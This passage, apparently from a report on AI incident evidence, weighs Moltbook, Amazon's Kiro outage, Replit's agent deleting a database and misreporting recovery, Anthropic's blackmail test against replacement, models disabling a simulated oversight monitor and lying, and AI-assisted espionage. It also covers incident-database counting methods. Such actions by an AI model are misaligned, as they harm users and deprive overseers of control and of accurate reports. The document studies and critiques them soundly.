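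The warning to designers is therefore still valid after Hamilton's correction. If they reward a weapon only for destroying targets and then penalise bad behaviour one case at a time, they may leave other bad options open. But the story is not evidence that any military system has behaved this way or is likely to. It involved no actual AI system, so it describes neither an incident nor a hazard under the OECD's definitions.

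### Who was writing on Moltbook?

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook on 28 January 2026 as a forum where AI agents would post and people would only watch. Many of the agents used OpenClaw, free software that runs on its owner's computer and can work with files and messaging apps. Within days, agents appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, declared humanity obsolete and begun to invent a private language. Elon Musk spoke of the "very early stages of the singularity". Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, shared a post calling for spaces where humans could not watch.

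Serious doubts about who was posting emerged on the fourth day. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found a key in the site's public code that let anyone read and change its database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, an outsider could take over any agent's account or rewrite any post. People could also post as an "agent" with a simple web request, because the site had no way to check whether an AI was behind an account. Wiz contacted Moltbook on the evening of 31 January, and the site closed the holes within about three hours.

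The database listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. That average is a poor guide to how people used the site. Gal Nagli of Wiz told the Associated Press that he had directed his agent to register a million users. If the 1.5 million included them, his test accounts made up two thirds of the total, and the other owners averaged about 29 agents each.

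On 6 February Fortune ran the Associated Press story *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) under a headline about agents starting a religion and plotting "to overthrow humans". The article itself was much more careful. Its opening mentioned people posing as AI, and it later covered Wiz's findings and Karpathy's newer description of the site as a "dumpster fire". Anyone who saw only the headline would have missed these doubts.

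Wiz had shown that people could pose as agents but had not measured how many did. Business Today (2026) relayed MIT Technology Review's finding that a person pretending to be a bot had written the post that Karpathy shared. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, found that several viral screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

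*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) gives the broadest estimate, based on the timing of posts. An OpenClaw agent runs on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, and decides each time whether to post. Li reasoned that an agent acting without human prompting would post at fairly regular intervals, and that a person telling it to post at once would break the pattern. To measure regularity, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a value of about 0.2. Gaps of half an hour, half an hour, 1 hour and 14 hours have the same average but give about 1.4. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

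Of the 55,932 agents in fourteen days of data, 9,838, fewer than a fifth, had posted at least five times, as the method requires. Li classed 15.3% of these as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced, and 29.9% as in between. These are percentages of accounts rather than posts. Li also looked for the origins of six viral themes and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four showed signs of human involvement, one came from the platform's design, and the evidence on the last was mixed.

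The best test of this method came by accident, when Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours after the security breach and reset every agent's login. Owners therefore had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, a much higher share than in the data as a whole. That would be expected if attentive people were behind those accounts.

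Two other checks did not support Li's classification. Li expected promotional language and the profiles of the agents' owners to be related to human influence, but neither had a statistically significant connection with timing. Li concludes that they capture different kinds of influence, but the result would look the same if timing were a weak indicator of who is in control.

Irregular timing can have causes other than human intervention, such as an unreliable computer, and a person can make accounts post at regular intervals. *Mind Viruses* (2026) examines a chain message that asked agents to post in a particular forum, copy the invitation into future posts and save the rule in their memory. Seven accounts that posted at equal rates, probably under one person's control, generated most of the traffic. Their timing alone would make them look autonomous. Some other agents followed the instructions,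 but there was no sign that their posts persuaded more agents to join, and the reposting stopped when the seven accounts stopped posting. Li did search separately for coordinated accounts, and found four that had produced 32% of all comments.

Li's 54.8% is therefore a rough estimate of the share of active accounts that showed signs of human intervention, which could range from writing a post to telling an agent to post now. Even an agent that nobody interrupts has had human direction, because owners write files that set its beliefs, personality and posting rules (*When Agents Talk*, 2026). Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes MIT Technology Review's description of the bots' own posts as "more puppetry than autonomy". That goes a little far, because an instruction to be philosophical does not determine what an agent will write. Stewart seems closer to the truth. He told the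 Associated Press that the content was probably a mixture of human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on a topic that a person had chosen.

These findings refute the claim that agents spontaneously turned against humanity. The claim would be weak even if an agent had written every word. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Huamani that models have learned from Reddit posts and science fiction, so an agent told to post on Moltbook will produce something that resembles both. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* suggests judging posts by their causes and effects in the outside world. For example, if an agent complains about its work on a cryptocurrency site, one can check whether it has been working on one. A manifesto that leads to no action does badly on this test.

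But agents under human control can still do harm. *When Agents Talk* points out that an owner can configure one to spread spam or manipulate others, and a poorly safeguarded model will do so at scale. The best-documented failure at Moltbook was more ordinary, and it is certain regardless of who wrote the posts. The open database exposed 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private conversations between agents, some of which contained passwords for other services. Wiz traced the problem to one missing security setting on the site, whose founder said he had not written "a single line of code" himself.

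### Amazon's outage

In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, stopped working in mainland China. The public learned of it on 20 February 2026 from the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’*. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

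The story stayed at the top of Techmeme, a widely read technology news site, for seven hours, according to GeekWire. Details changed as the story spread. A Reuters summary, which the Philippine broadcaster DZRH News carried as *Amazon's cloud was hit by two outages involving AI tools in December* (2026), dated both outages to December. The Financial Times had dated only one of them to that month and described the other as earlier.

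Amazon published a rebuttal the same afternoon. Slashdot's *Was an Amazon Service Taken Down By Its AI Coding Bot?* put the rebuttal above its original item. But GeekWire noted that the Financial Times article had included the core of Amazon's defence from the start.

| Point | The Financial Times' sources | Amazon's position |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the outage | 13 hours, affecting a system that customers use | "Brief", and limited to a tool for tracking cloud costs in one of 39 regions |
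| Kiro's part | It chose to delete and recreate the environment | A "coincidence", since any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem |
| Access | AI tools had the same permissions as their operators, and nobody else had to approve the changes | An engineer had broader permissions than expected, and Kiro asks for authorisation by default |
| Another disruption | An earlier one involved Amazon's Q Developer tool | It did not affect AWS |

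The two sides disagree less about the other disruption than the rebuttal suggests, because Amazon accepts that something happened but disputes which part of the company it affected. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". But it had told the Financial Times that user error was the cause "in both instances", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere in Amazon.

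The accounts of Kiro's role are also compatible, because an agent can choose a destructive action while a person's mistake gives it the access to carry that action out. If the sources are right, the outage would not have happened without both, and a second engineer's review might have prevented it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which is sensible on either account.

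Amazon is right that any tool with too much access could have deleted the environment, but that does not show that every tool or engineer was equally likely to do it. Suppose engineers with such access delete a live system by mistake once in 10,000 tasks when they work by hand, and once in 1,000 when they leave the task to an agent. Correct permissions would prevent the outages in both groups, but without them, using the agent would make an outage ten times as likely. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To check this, an outsider would need to know how many changes people and agents make, how risky those changes are, and how many go wrong.

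Outsiders can check very little of this. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that Amazon never shared its internal report on the outage. Amazon's public statement confirms the interruption, the service involved and the faulty access settings. It does not address whether Kiro deleted the environment, and that omission does not confirm that it did. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether those sources saw the logs or heard about them from colleagues. Some Amazon employees were sceptical of the company's target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week, while Amazon sells Kiro and so has a reason to defend it. The internal report and the agent's logs would settle most of the dispute.

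A similar dispute followed in March, after four serious incidents on Amazon's shopping site in one week. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted an internal briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the newspaper had seen two versions of the note, and that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Outsiders can't tell whether the reference was deleted because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing.

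Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still described the cause as "unrelated to AI", because its systems had allowed the engineer's error to do more damage than it should have. By that standard, the invented citations in *Mata* were also unrelated to AI, since Schwartz could have checked them before his colleague filed the brief. The standard makes sense for deciding which employee or access setting to correct, but it is much less useful to a customer who wants to know how often an AI tool gives bad advice.

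The evidence looks different when a company accepts its agent's role, as the coding company Replit did in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's AI agent. He had told it to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin posted screenshots, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable. The agent had also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, which turned out to be wrong, so a model's own explanation of a failure needs checking like any other claim.

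Replit responded in part by separating the databases that developers use for testing from live ones. It changed access, much as Amazon did, but did not deny that its agent had done the damage. This acknowledged case shows that a coding agent can destroy live data if it has access to it. Companies can use this evidence to decide what their own agents may access, even without knowing what Kiro did in December.

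## Laboratory tests and company disclosures reported as incidents

Amazon and Replit had to respond to other people's accounts of what their agents had done, but two of the best-known AI stories of 2025 came from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models involved. In May, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had threatened to blackmail an engineer in an invented scenario. In November, it reported that hackers had used Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign. Headlines presented both as things an AI system had done, although no real person was blackmailed.

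### The blackmail test

Anthropic described the test in the model's system card, a document of about 120 pages on its testing. Testers had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. According to the passage Willison quotes, the emails implied that another AI system would soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an extramarital affair. The testers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

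The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs when the emails described the new system as more capable but with the same values, and more often when they implied that its values were different. Testers can change a detail like this and run the scenario again, which nobody can do with a past event.

Several headlines did not say that the blackmail took place in a fictional scenario. The Decoder ran the headline "Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced". Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* began by saying that the model could blackmail developers and "isn't afraid to use it", which implies a real victim and attributes courage to the model. The articles themselves gave more context. Fox Business explained that the company was fictional and the emails fabricated,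 and Fortune (2025) called the scenario a "fictional test" in its opening summary.

Readers could also assume that the blackmail was why Anthropic had just rated the model a "significantly higher risk", level 3 on its four-point scale. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) covers the two together, but explains that the rating mostly concerned help with nuclear and biological weapons.

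### From a test to an event

The 84% is a share of runs of one scenario. To estimate how often a model would blackmail people in ordinary use, one would also need to know how often it gets into such a situation:

**harm per use = chance that the situation arises × chance that the model acts this way in it**

The test gives an estimate of how often the model makes the attempt in one version of the situation, but nobody has measured how often the situation arises in use. If it arose in 1 in 10 million uses and the model behaved as in the test, there would be about 8 attempts in every 100 million uses. If it arose in 1 in 10 billion, there would be about 8 in every 100 billion.

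Even the second factor could be different outside the laboratory. Real emails rarely set out a motive and a secret so neatly, and most users don't tell an assistant to think about its own goals. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also notes that models have become better at telling tests from real use. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use, or it might treat an obviously contrived story as fiction and play its part.

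According to Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic later tested 16 models, including some from other companies, and emphasised that the problem was not unique to its own models. This makes a quirk of Claude a less likely explanation, but it does not make the scenario more like ordinary use.

The test was not an incident under the OECD's definition, because it harmed nobody. It is arguably evidence of a hazard, since a model that tends to make threats might do harm if a company gave it access to real email.

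A test has several advantages over an incident as evidence, because the testers know which version of the model they used, everything they told it and how many times they ran it, and other researchers can rebuild the scenario and check the result. An incident shows that the circumstances leading to a failure occur outside a laboratory, that existing safeguards did not prevent the harm, and how serious the harm was. A test of how often ChatGPT invents court decisions could not have revealed that Schwartz and LoDuca would file them without checking.

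Threats have also appeared in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues cite an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". This was a real exchange, but it consisted only of words. The laboratory scenario also gave the model a secret to expose and a reason to expose it. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether such outputs foreshadow more harmful behaviour.

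### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic says the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The company confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

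According to Anthropic, the attackers claimed to be security staff running legitimate tests and divided the work into tasks that each looked harmless. Claude did 80–90% of the "tactical" work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The company banned the accounts and notified the authorities and affected organisations. It also disclosed that Claude had often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up data, including login details that did not work. This makes the account somewhat more believable, because it reflects badly on the product and weakens the most dramatic claim.

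The public evidence was thin.

| Claim | Basis that Anthropic gave | What it did not publish |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 targets and a handful of intrusions | Its own investigation | The targets' names |
| Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work | The speed, number and pattern of requests | The logs, or how it divided the work between Claude and people |
| A Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible | None in the report; later, overlaps with known groups, the choice of targets and working hours | The overlapping infrastructure and some other evidence |
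| The first documented attack of its kind | Its own belief | Comparable data from other AI companies |

Security researchers objected mainly to the missing technical details. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the British researcher Kevin Beaumont complained about the lack of "indicators of compromise", which are traces such as internet addresses and file signatures that other organisations can look for in their own systems. He added that the attackers' techniques were standard ones that existing defences could detect. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but pointed out that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had sped up, how often people had stepped in, or how reliable the output was.

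Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research laboratories, so some outsiders may have been able to check parts of the account, but the public could not. More openness was possible. The Stack notes that a month earlier the security firm Volexity had published technical indicators for another suspected Chinese group that it believed was using language models.

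Others questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. A motive for publishing a claim does not make it false, and LeCun had an interest too, because Meta competed with Anthropic and released open models.

The attribution to China is also uncertain. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. Klein pointed out that the group kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed inactive on a Chinese holiday. These details fit his explanation, but they could also fit a group in the same time zone that does not work for the state.

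The 80–90% figure depends on what counts as work. Klein told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the software framework that directed Claude, which people did. If the campaign took 1,000 hours of tactical work and Claude did 900 of them, its share would be 90%. If people spent another 500 hours building the framework, Claude's share of the total would be 900 / 1,500 = 60%. Both figures would be accurate, but "largely without human intervention" would be a poor summary of the second. Klein's estimate that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten is perhaps easier to interpret, though the campaign still needed human operators.

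### Many citations of one source

Within weeks, official bodies were citing the campaign. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) refers to a "partially autonomous" Chinese operation and cites Anthropic's report. At the resulting hearing in December, Anthropic's Logan Graham repeated the 80–90% figure, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues hacking techniques, uses Anthropic's codename for the group in its entry on the campaign but calls the link to China only "likely". The AI Incident Database includes an article based on the disclosure, but none of these sources independently confirms it.

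Some details changed as others repeated Anthropic's account. Rob Lee, in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, called the campaign "something that actually happened" and said it had about 30 "US targets", whereas Anthropic had said the targets were in multiple countries. Bengio and colleagues attribute the 80–90% figure to "one AI developer", but elsewhere in the same chapter they state without attribution that at least one real incident involved semi-autonomous hacking.

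A single source with a stake in the story is weak evidence even if everyone involved is honest. Anthropic could see what the attackers asked Claude to do, but not most of what they did without it, so even an honest investigator there could easily overestimate Claude's share of the work.

Suppose a reader starts with a 50% probability that Claude did most of the work. Suppose also that Anthropic's investigators would reach that conclusion 90% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. Their report should then raise the reader's probability to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4), or about 69%. If outside experts could examine the logs and catch most mistakes, so that a false conclusion survived only 5% of the time, the probability would rise to about 95%. These numbers are invented, but they show that outside checking can make a claim much more credible even if the company is no more truthful.

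Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, acknowledges that its cases are the most notable and novel, not typical misuse. It says that the methods used in the 2025 campaign have spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Publicly available software now reproduces much of the framework that took so much human effort to build. If so, Klein's point that such a framework is hard to build is less reassuring than it was in 2025.

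This later report is better evidence than the first in some respects, because it includes indicators of compromise and one of its cases overlaps with research by others. In that case, Anthropic describes a suspected Russian group that compromised hotel internet services to reach its targets, and notes that Microsoft had published a report on the same method in July 2026. Microsoft's report supports Anthropic's account of the method, but not necessarily its account of Claude's part in it. The later report also doesn't change the evidence for the 2025 campaign, which probably took place but whose details the public has to take largely on trust.

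### Why the trend in cyberattacks is unclassifiable

Mengesha and colleagues tried to study cyberattacks with the method they had used for suicidal conversations. They asked how many financial companies with at least 1,000 employees suffered data breaches after attacks that used AI, and compared the year to October 2024 with the year to October 2025. They concluded that the evidence could not support an answer.

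The incident databases had too few matching incidents to be much help. The AIID contained one for the first year and two for the second, and the OECD's monitor contained three and four. Mengesha and colleagues therefore used annual reports by the telecommunications company Verizon, which collects data from investigators, insurers and police.

| Verizon's recorded breaches in finance and insurance | Year to October 2024 | Year to October 2025 |
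|---|---|---|
| Organisations of all sizes | 927 | 1,300 |
| Organisations known to be large | 117 | 50 |
| Organisations of unknown size | 648 | 892 |

Breaches rose by about 40% across the sector but fell by more than half among organisations known to be large. Mengesha and colleagues think the fall is probably noise, partly because the organisations that supply Verizon's data change from year to year. The organisation's size was unknown in about 70% of cases in both years, which is more than enough to hide a rise among large organisations. No source recorded which breaches involved AI, and the researchers assumed that nearly all sophisticated attacks now did.

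Exposure, the number of attacks including those that failed, was even harder to estimate, because attackers "declare nothing" and companies seldom report attacks they stop. Without a trend in either breaches or attacks, nobody can tell whether each attack has become more likely to succeed. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that governments might be able to find out, because financial companies report breaches to them confidentially.

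Anthropic's disclosure would not have solved the problem. The campaign falls within the second year and its targets included financial institutions, but Anthropic did not say whether any of the successful intrusions was at one. Anthropic also gave Verizon figures on 793 attackers who had broken its rules between March 2025 and February 2026. The median attacker sought help with about 15 known hacking techniques, and the most extreme sought help with 40 to 50. Verizon concluded that attackers were mainly using AI to automate and scale up familiar methods. These figures are more useful in principle because they cover typical attackers as well as extreme ones, although they also come from Anthropic.

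### Harms that have not happened yet

Better reporting would make incident records more complete, but they would still contain only events that had already happened. This is acceptable for many products, because the first failures give a warning that protects later users. It is a serious weakness if the first failure could be a catastrophe. The most extreme case Bengio and colleagues consider is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

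A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is low. If a catastrophe had a 5% chance of happening each year, the probability of four years without one would be 0.95⁴, or about 81%. At 0.1% a year, it would be 99.6%. Four quiet years are therefore almost as likely at 5% as at 0.1%, although the risk is fifty times as great. The record is even less informative if systems are changing quickly, because the quiet years involved weaker models than the ones people are worried about.

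Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". Rules made too early may be useless or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. They sort risks by the evidence available rather than giving incidents, tests and expert opinion fixed weights. They consider the real-world evidence of harms from AI-generated media robust, but say that data on the prevalence of many of these harms remain limited. For risks from future systems, they rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

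They use each kind of evidence cautiously when discussing loss of control. They identify three conditions for it: the capability to escape control, a tendency to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. The blackmail test bears mainly on the tendency. The espionage campaign bears on capability, but people chose its goals, so it provides little evidence that a model would attack anyone on its own initiative. Neither helps much in predicting what access companies will give future systems.

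Bengio and colleagues judged from evidence published before December 2025 that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control. Models had shown some relevant behaviours in laboratories, but usually failed in basic ways or were detected. Experts disagreed widely about the future. Some considered loss of control implausible, while others took the possibility of human extinction seriously. Bengio and colleagues report this range rather than an average, and trace it to different assumptions about capabilities, behaviour and deployment.

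### Warnings before the first event

One reply to the argument about missing precedents is that disasters often have less serious precursors. Suppose a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail at once, each fails in 1% of operations, and the failures are independent. In 10,000 operations, exactly one safeguard would fail about 294 times on average and exactly two about 3 times, but the expected number of catastrophes would be only 0.01. Someone who recorded these near misses would have many cases to study long before the first catastrophe.

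This works only if people notice the near misses and report them, and companies may not report them unless the law requires it. The calculation also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If a model that can get past one safeguard can usually get past the others, multiplying 1% by itself will greatly underestimate how often double failures and catastrophes happen. Bengio and colleagues recommend several independent layers of protection, but warn that AI agents built on the same model may fail in the same way.

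Researchers can deliberately produce precursors of failures in tests. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. The experiment shows that some models will do this under some conditions, and it gives engineers something to fix. Because the instruction was extreme, it is poor evidence of how often models would do the same in ordinary use. Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret, because the model may have recognised that it was being tested.

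Tests can also miss failures that depend on how people use a product. In a study that Bengio and colleagues cite, training language models to sound warm raised their error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points, including on medical advice, but barely changed their scores on standard tests. Only incidents or studies of real use are likely to reveal a harm that nobody thought to test for.

Theory can identify a danger before any test or incident. Researchers reasoned that a system could learn the wrong goal if that goal and the intended one always coincided during training. They trained an agent in a game to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The experiment confirmed, without a real-world accident, that the mechanism is real. It did not show that the mechanism will lead to a catastrophe, which would take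 many further steps.

Companies already use this kind of evidence to make decisions about biological weapons. In 2025, several released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Claude Opus 4's level 3 rating, which many readers will have associated with blackmail, also came with additional safeguards. The companies added these protections without waiting for an attack. If their tests overstated the danger, the safeguards added some cost and probably led the models to refuse some legitimate questions. Understating the danger would have been a much worse mistake.

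## Two databases built from the news

TIME magazine, Stanford's AI Index and the paper on insuring AI systems all rely on counts from the AIID. The OECD built its own monitor, AIM, to inform policy. Whether a rise in either count is evidence of more harm depends on how the database counts incidents from news articles.

Work on the AIID began in late 2018, according to McGregor (2026) in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*. Ledford (2025) reports in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* that the AIID opened in 2020 with support from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, and that AIM followed in 2023. When Mengesha and colleagues compared the two in 2026, the AIID held 1,460 incidents, while AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. AIM has grown quickly since then, with the OECD's site listing about 18,100 incidents and hazards in early October 2026 and about 19,720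 two months later.

### From submission to incident in the AIID

An AIID entry usually begins when someone submits a news article, or less often an academic paper, a legal filing or a social media post. By the time of the comparison, the database had received 5,866 submissions. Of these, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932, an average of 40 each, and an unknown number of anonymous people had sent the other 934. Most contributors submit articles about incidents that they happen to read. Some also use keyword alerts or run searches, sometimes with machine translation to cover other languages.

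An editor then decides whether the article describes a distinct event that fits the AIID's definition. If the event already has an entry, the editor adds the article to it as another report. Otherwise the editor creates a new incident with its own number, title and date. When journalists treat several closely related events as one unfolding story, the editors sometimes group them under one title.

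With so few contributors, the count can change because one of them becomes busier or stops. This is fairly easy to check in the AIID, whose *Apps and Summaries* page links to a ranking of contributors, a daily calendar of their submissions, and a chart of the delay between each incident and its first report. Anyone can also download the whole database.

### From article to incident in AIM

AIM has no contributors. The OECD describes a process that runs every day:

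1. **Retrieval.** A commercial service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". AIM takes the events tagged with concepts such as machine learning or facial recognition, about 1,000 a day.
2. **Sorting events.** A small language model reads a summary of each event and removes those that seem irrelevant. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
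3. **Checking articles.** The models classify each article from its own text, and the event takes the most common label. If two of an event's three articles describe only a possible harm, an "incident" becomes a "hazard".
4. **Description.** Another model writes the title, the summary and details such as the country and type of harm. It works from three articles, chosen from the highest-ranked outlets in their countries.
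5. **Grouping.** Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it does not, AIM gets a new entry.

The published method does not mention a person checking individual entries. Its majority vote also measures agreement among articles rather than accuracy, so five outlets that rewrite the same news agency story can outvote the one local reporter who checked it.

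The OECD gives two figures for how many incidents and hazards this process finds per day, around 10 in one part of its description and an average of 30 in another. The totals on its site rose by about 25 a day between early October and early December 2026. The higher figure therefore seems closer to the current rate, unless many of the additions were older events.

### How one event becomes several

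AIM collects articles about an event for four days after Event Registry first registers it. This covers the peak of media attention, but the OECD warns that articles published later are likely to end up as a separate event.

Suppose a delivery robot injures a pedestrian. Articles published within the first few days go into one entry. The pedestrian sues six weeks later, a regulator publishes its findings after five months, and the company settles after a year. Each of these stories reaches AIM as a new event. The grouping step may still connect them to the original, but a summary of a settlement can look quite different from a summary of an accident. If grouping fails each time, AIM records one injury as four incidents. An AIID editor would normally add all the articles to the first entry.

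AIM lists the 2023 Samsung leak again with a date in 2026, so such duplicates can appear years later. Nearly all of AIM's matches on chatbots and self-harm in 2025 were duplicates or composite reports.

Duplicates would barely distort a trend if their share of entries stayed constant, but there is reason to expect that share to grow. Every new incident adds to the stock of old ones that can still lead to a lawsuit, a verdict or an anniversary article. If, for example, 100 new incidents happened each year and each past incident had a 20% chance of generating one extra entry in any later year, the database would gain 100 entries in the first year and, on average, 120 in the second and 140 in the third. The yearly count would rise by 40% even though the number of new incidents stayed the same.

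### Six hundred incidents or 57

Ledford searched both databases for harm to workers and found 600 incidents in AIM and 57 in the AIID. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't mean the databases conflict on how often AI harms workers.

| | AIM | AIID |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2023 to 1 August 2024 | Everything up to 1 August 2024 |
| Country | United States | Any |
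| How Ledford found the incidents | Used AIM's automatic label for "workers" | Searched for seven terms, then judged each match |
| Harms that had not happened | Included; 35% of the total | Excluded |
| Result | 600 incidents | 57 incidents |

Removing the future threats would leave about 390 incidents in AIM, still nearly seven times the AIID's figure, even though the AIM search covered only one country and 19 months. Much of what remains could reflect AIM's broad label, which covers people whose jobs AI systems change as well as the engineers who build them. Ledford's selection was much narrower and excluded, for example, hiring and firing at AI companies. The results also predate AIM's current method, which the OECD introduced in November 2024.

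Searching the AIID posed a different difficulty because it had no filter for workers. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" concerned labour, but they involved only software that sets shifts. Of the 33 incidents that matched "compensation", 11 were relevant. Ledford had to read the reports to tell which, and sometimes one article treated an incident as a labour story while another did not.

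In AIM, worker incidents were concentrated in arts and entertainment, and 70% of the incidents in that sector were future threats. Ledford points to the heavy coverage of the Hollywood strikes, where actors and writers demanded limits on AI. A policymaker who relied on this distribution would conclude that performers are in more danger than warehouse staff. Ledford concludes that neither database describes risks to workers well enough to support comprehensive policy.

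### Problems that careful editing doesn't remove

The AIID's human editors avoid many of the duplicates found in AIM, but some cases are still hard to count. Paeth and colleagues reviewed the AIID when it had just over 750 incidents, and they describe four kinds of such cases.

Some harms have no clear dates. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty component came into use, and hard to say when the harm ended, since some families fell into serious financial difficulty and many children went into foster care. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or thousands, and the AIID has a single entry for it. For disinformation campaigns, its editors create a separate incident when there is enough reporting on one event, such as a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the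 wife of Ukraine's president. Otherwise they record the whole campaign as one incident. This rule is workable for filing, but it makes the number of incidents depend on how much detail journalists provide.

A widely used product can also repeat the same fault many times. A translation program that assigns genders to professions will do so for everyone who enters a similar sentence. Paeth and colleagues propose recording such repeats as "variants" of a known incident if they share its causes, involve the same system and produce similar harm. They also see a role for specialised collections, such as the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database. Variants would save editors much work, but the number of incidents would then be closer to a count of different failures than a count of harms. The two counts can differ greatly. By one estimate that TIME cited in January 2026, the chatbot Grok was producing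 6,700 sexualised images an hour. If each image counted as an incident, one hour would have produced more than four times as many incidents as the AIID collected in its first six years.

Harm to society as a whole may have no identifiable victim. AIID Incident 348 concerns a report that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. No particular viewer was clearly worse off for seeing one, yet the effect on public debate could be serious. The AIID includes such cases, which Paeth and colleagues concede are among the hardest to analyse or compare with others. They advise anyone running a reporting system to work out how to investigate harm to groups when no harmed individuals can be identified, but this advice leaves the problem largely unsolved.

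The last difficulty is uncertainty about cause. If a company connects a language model to its own documents and gets a harmful answer, the model's developer may never have seen the documents, the company cannot inspect the model, and the logs may be incomplete or lost. The people who classify an incident mark its causes as "known" or "potential". They also save the relevant passage from the article and their reasons, so that others can revise the label when better evidence appears. At the time of the review, 188 incidents, about a quarter of the database, had been classified this way.

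These remedies make individual entries more trustworthy and useful, but none of them makes the number of entries rise and fall with the amount of harm.

### When editors go looking

Daniel Atherton, one of the AIID's editors, publishes a quarterly *AI Incident Roundup* that lists new entries. The numbering in the roundups of November 2025 and February, May and August 2026 gives the size of each batch.

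| Period in which the AIID added the entries | New incidents |
|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 |

The last batch was 36% larger than the one before, and a good part of the increase came from entries about Kosovo. Reports of AI-generated videos around the country's June 2026 election led Atherton to read local coverage and then search for earlier cases that the foreign press had missed. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, including 14 of the 25 that Atherton groups under political influence operations. Without those 15, the increase would have been 22%. In the previous quarter, a similar search of Balkan media had turned up fake endorsements of medical products in Croatia and Bulgaria, many of them from 2024.

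Atherton says that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurred in a country or period. The searches make the AIID a better archive because they preserve cases that English-language coverage would have left out. But the number of new entries then depends partly on what an editor chose to investigate, so it is a worse indicator of trends.

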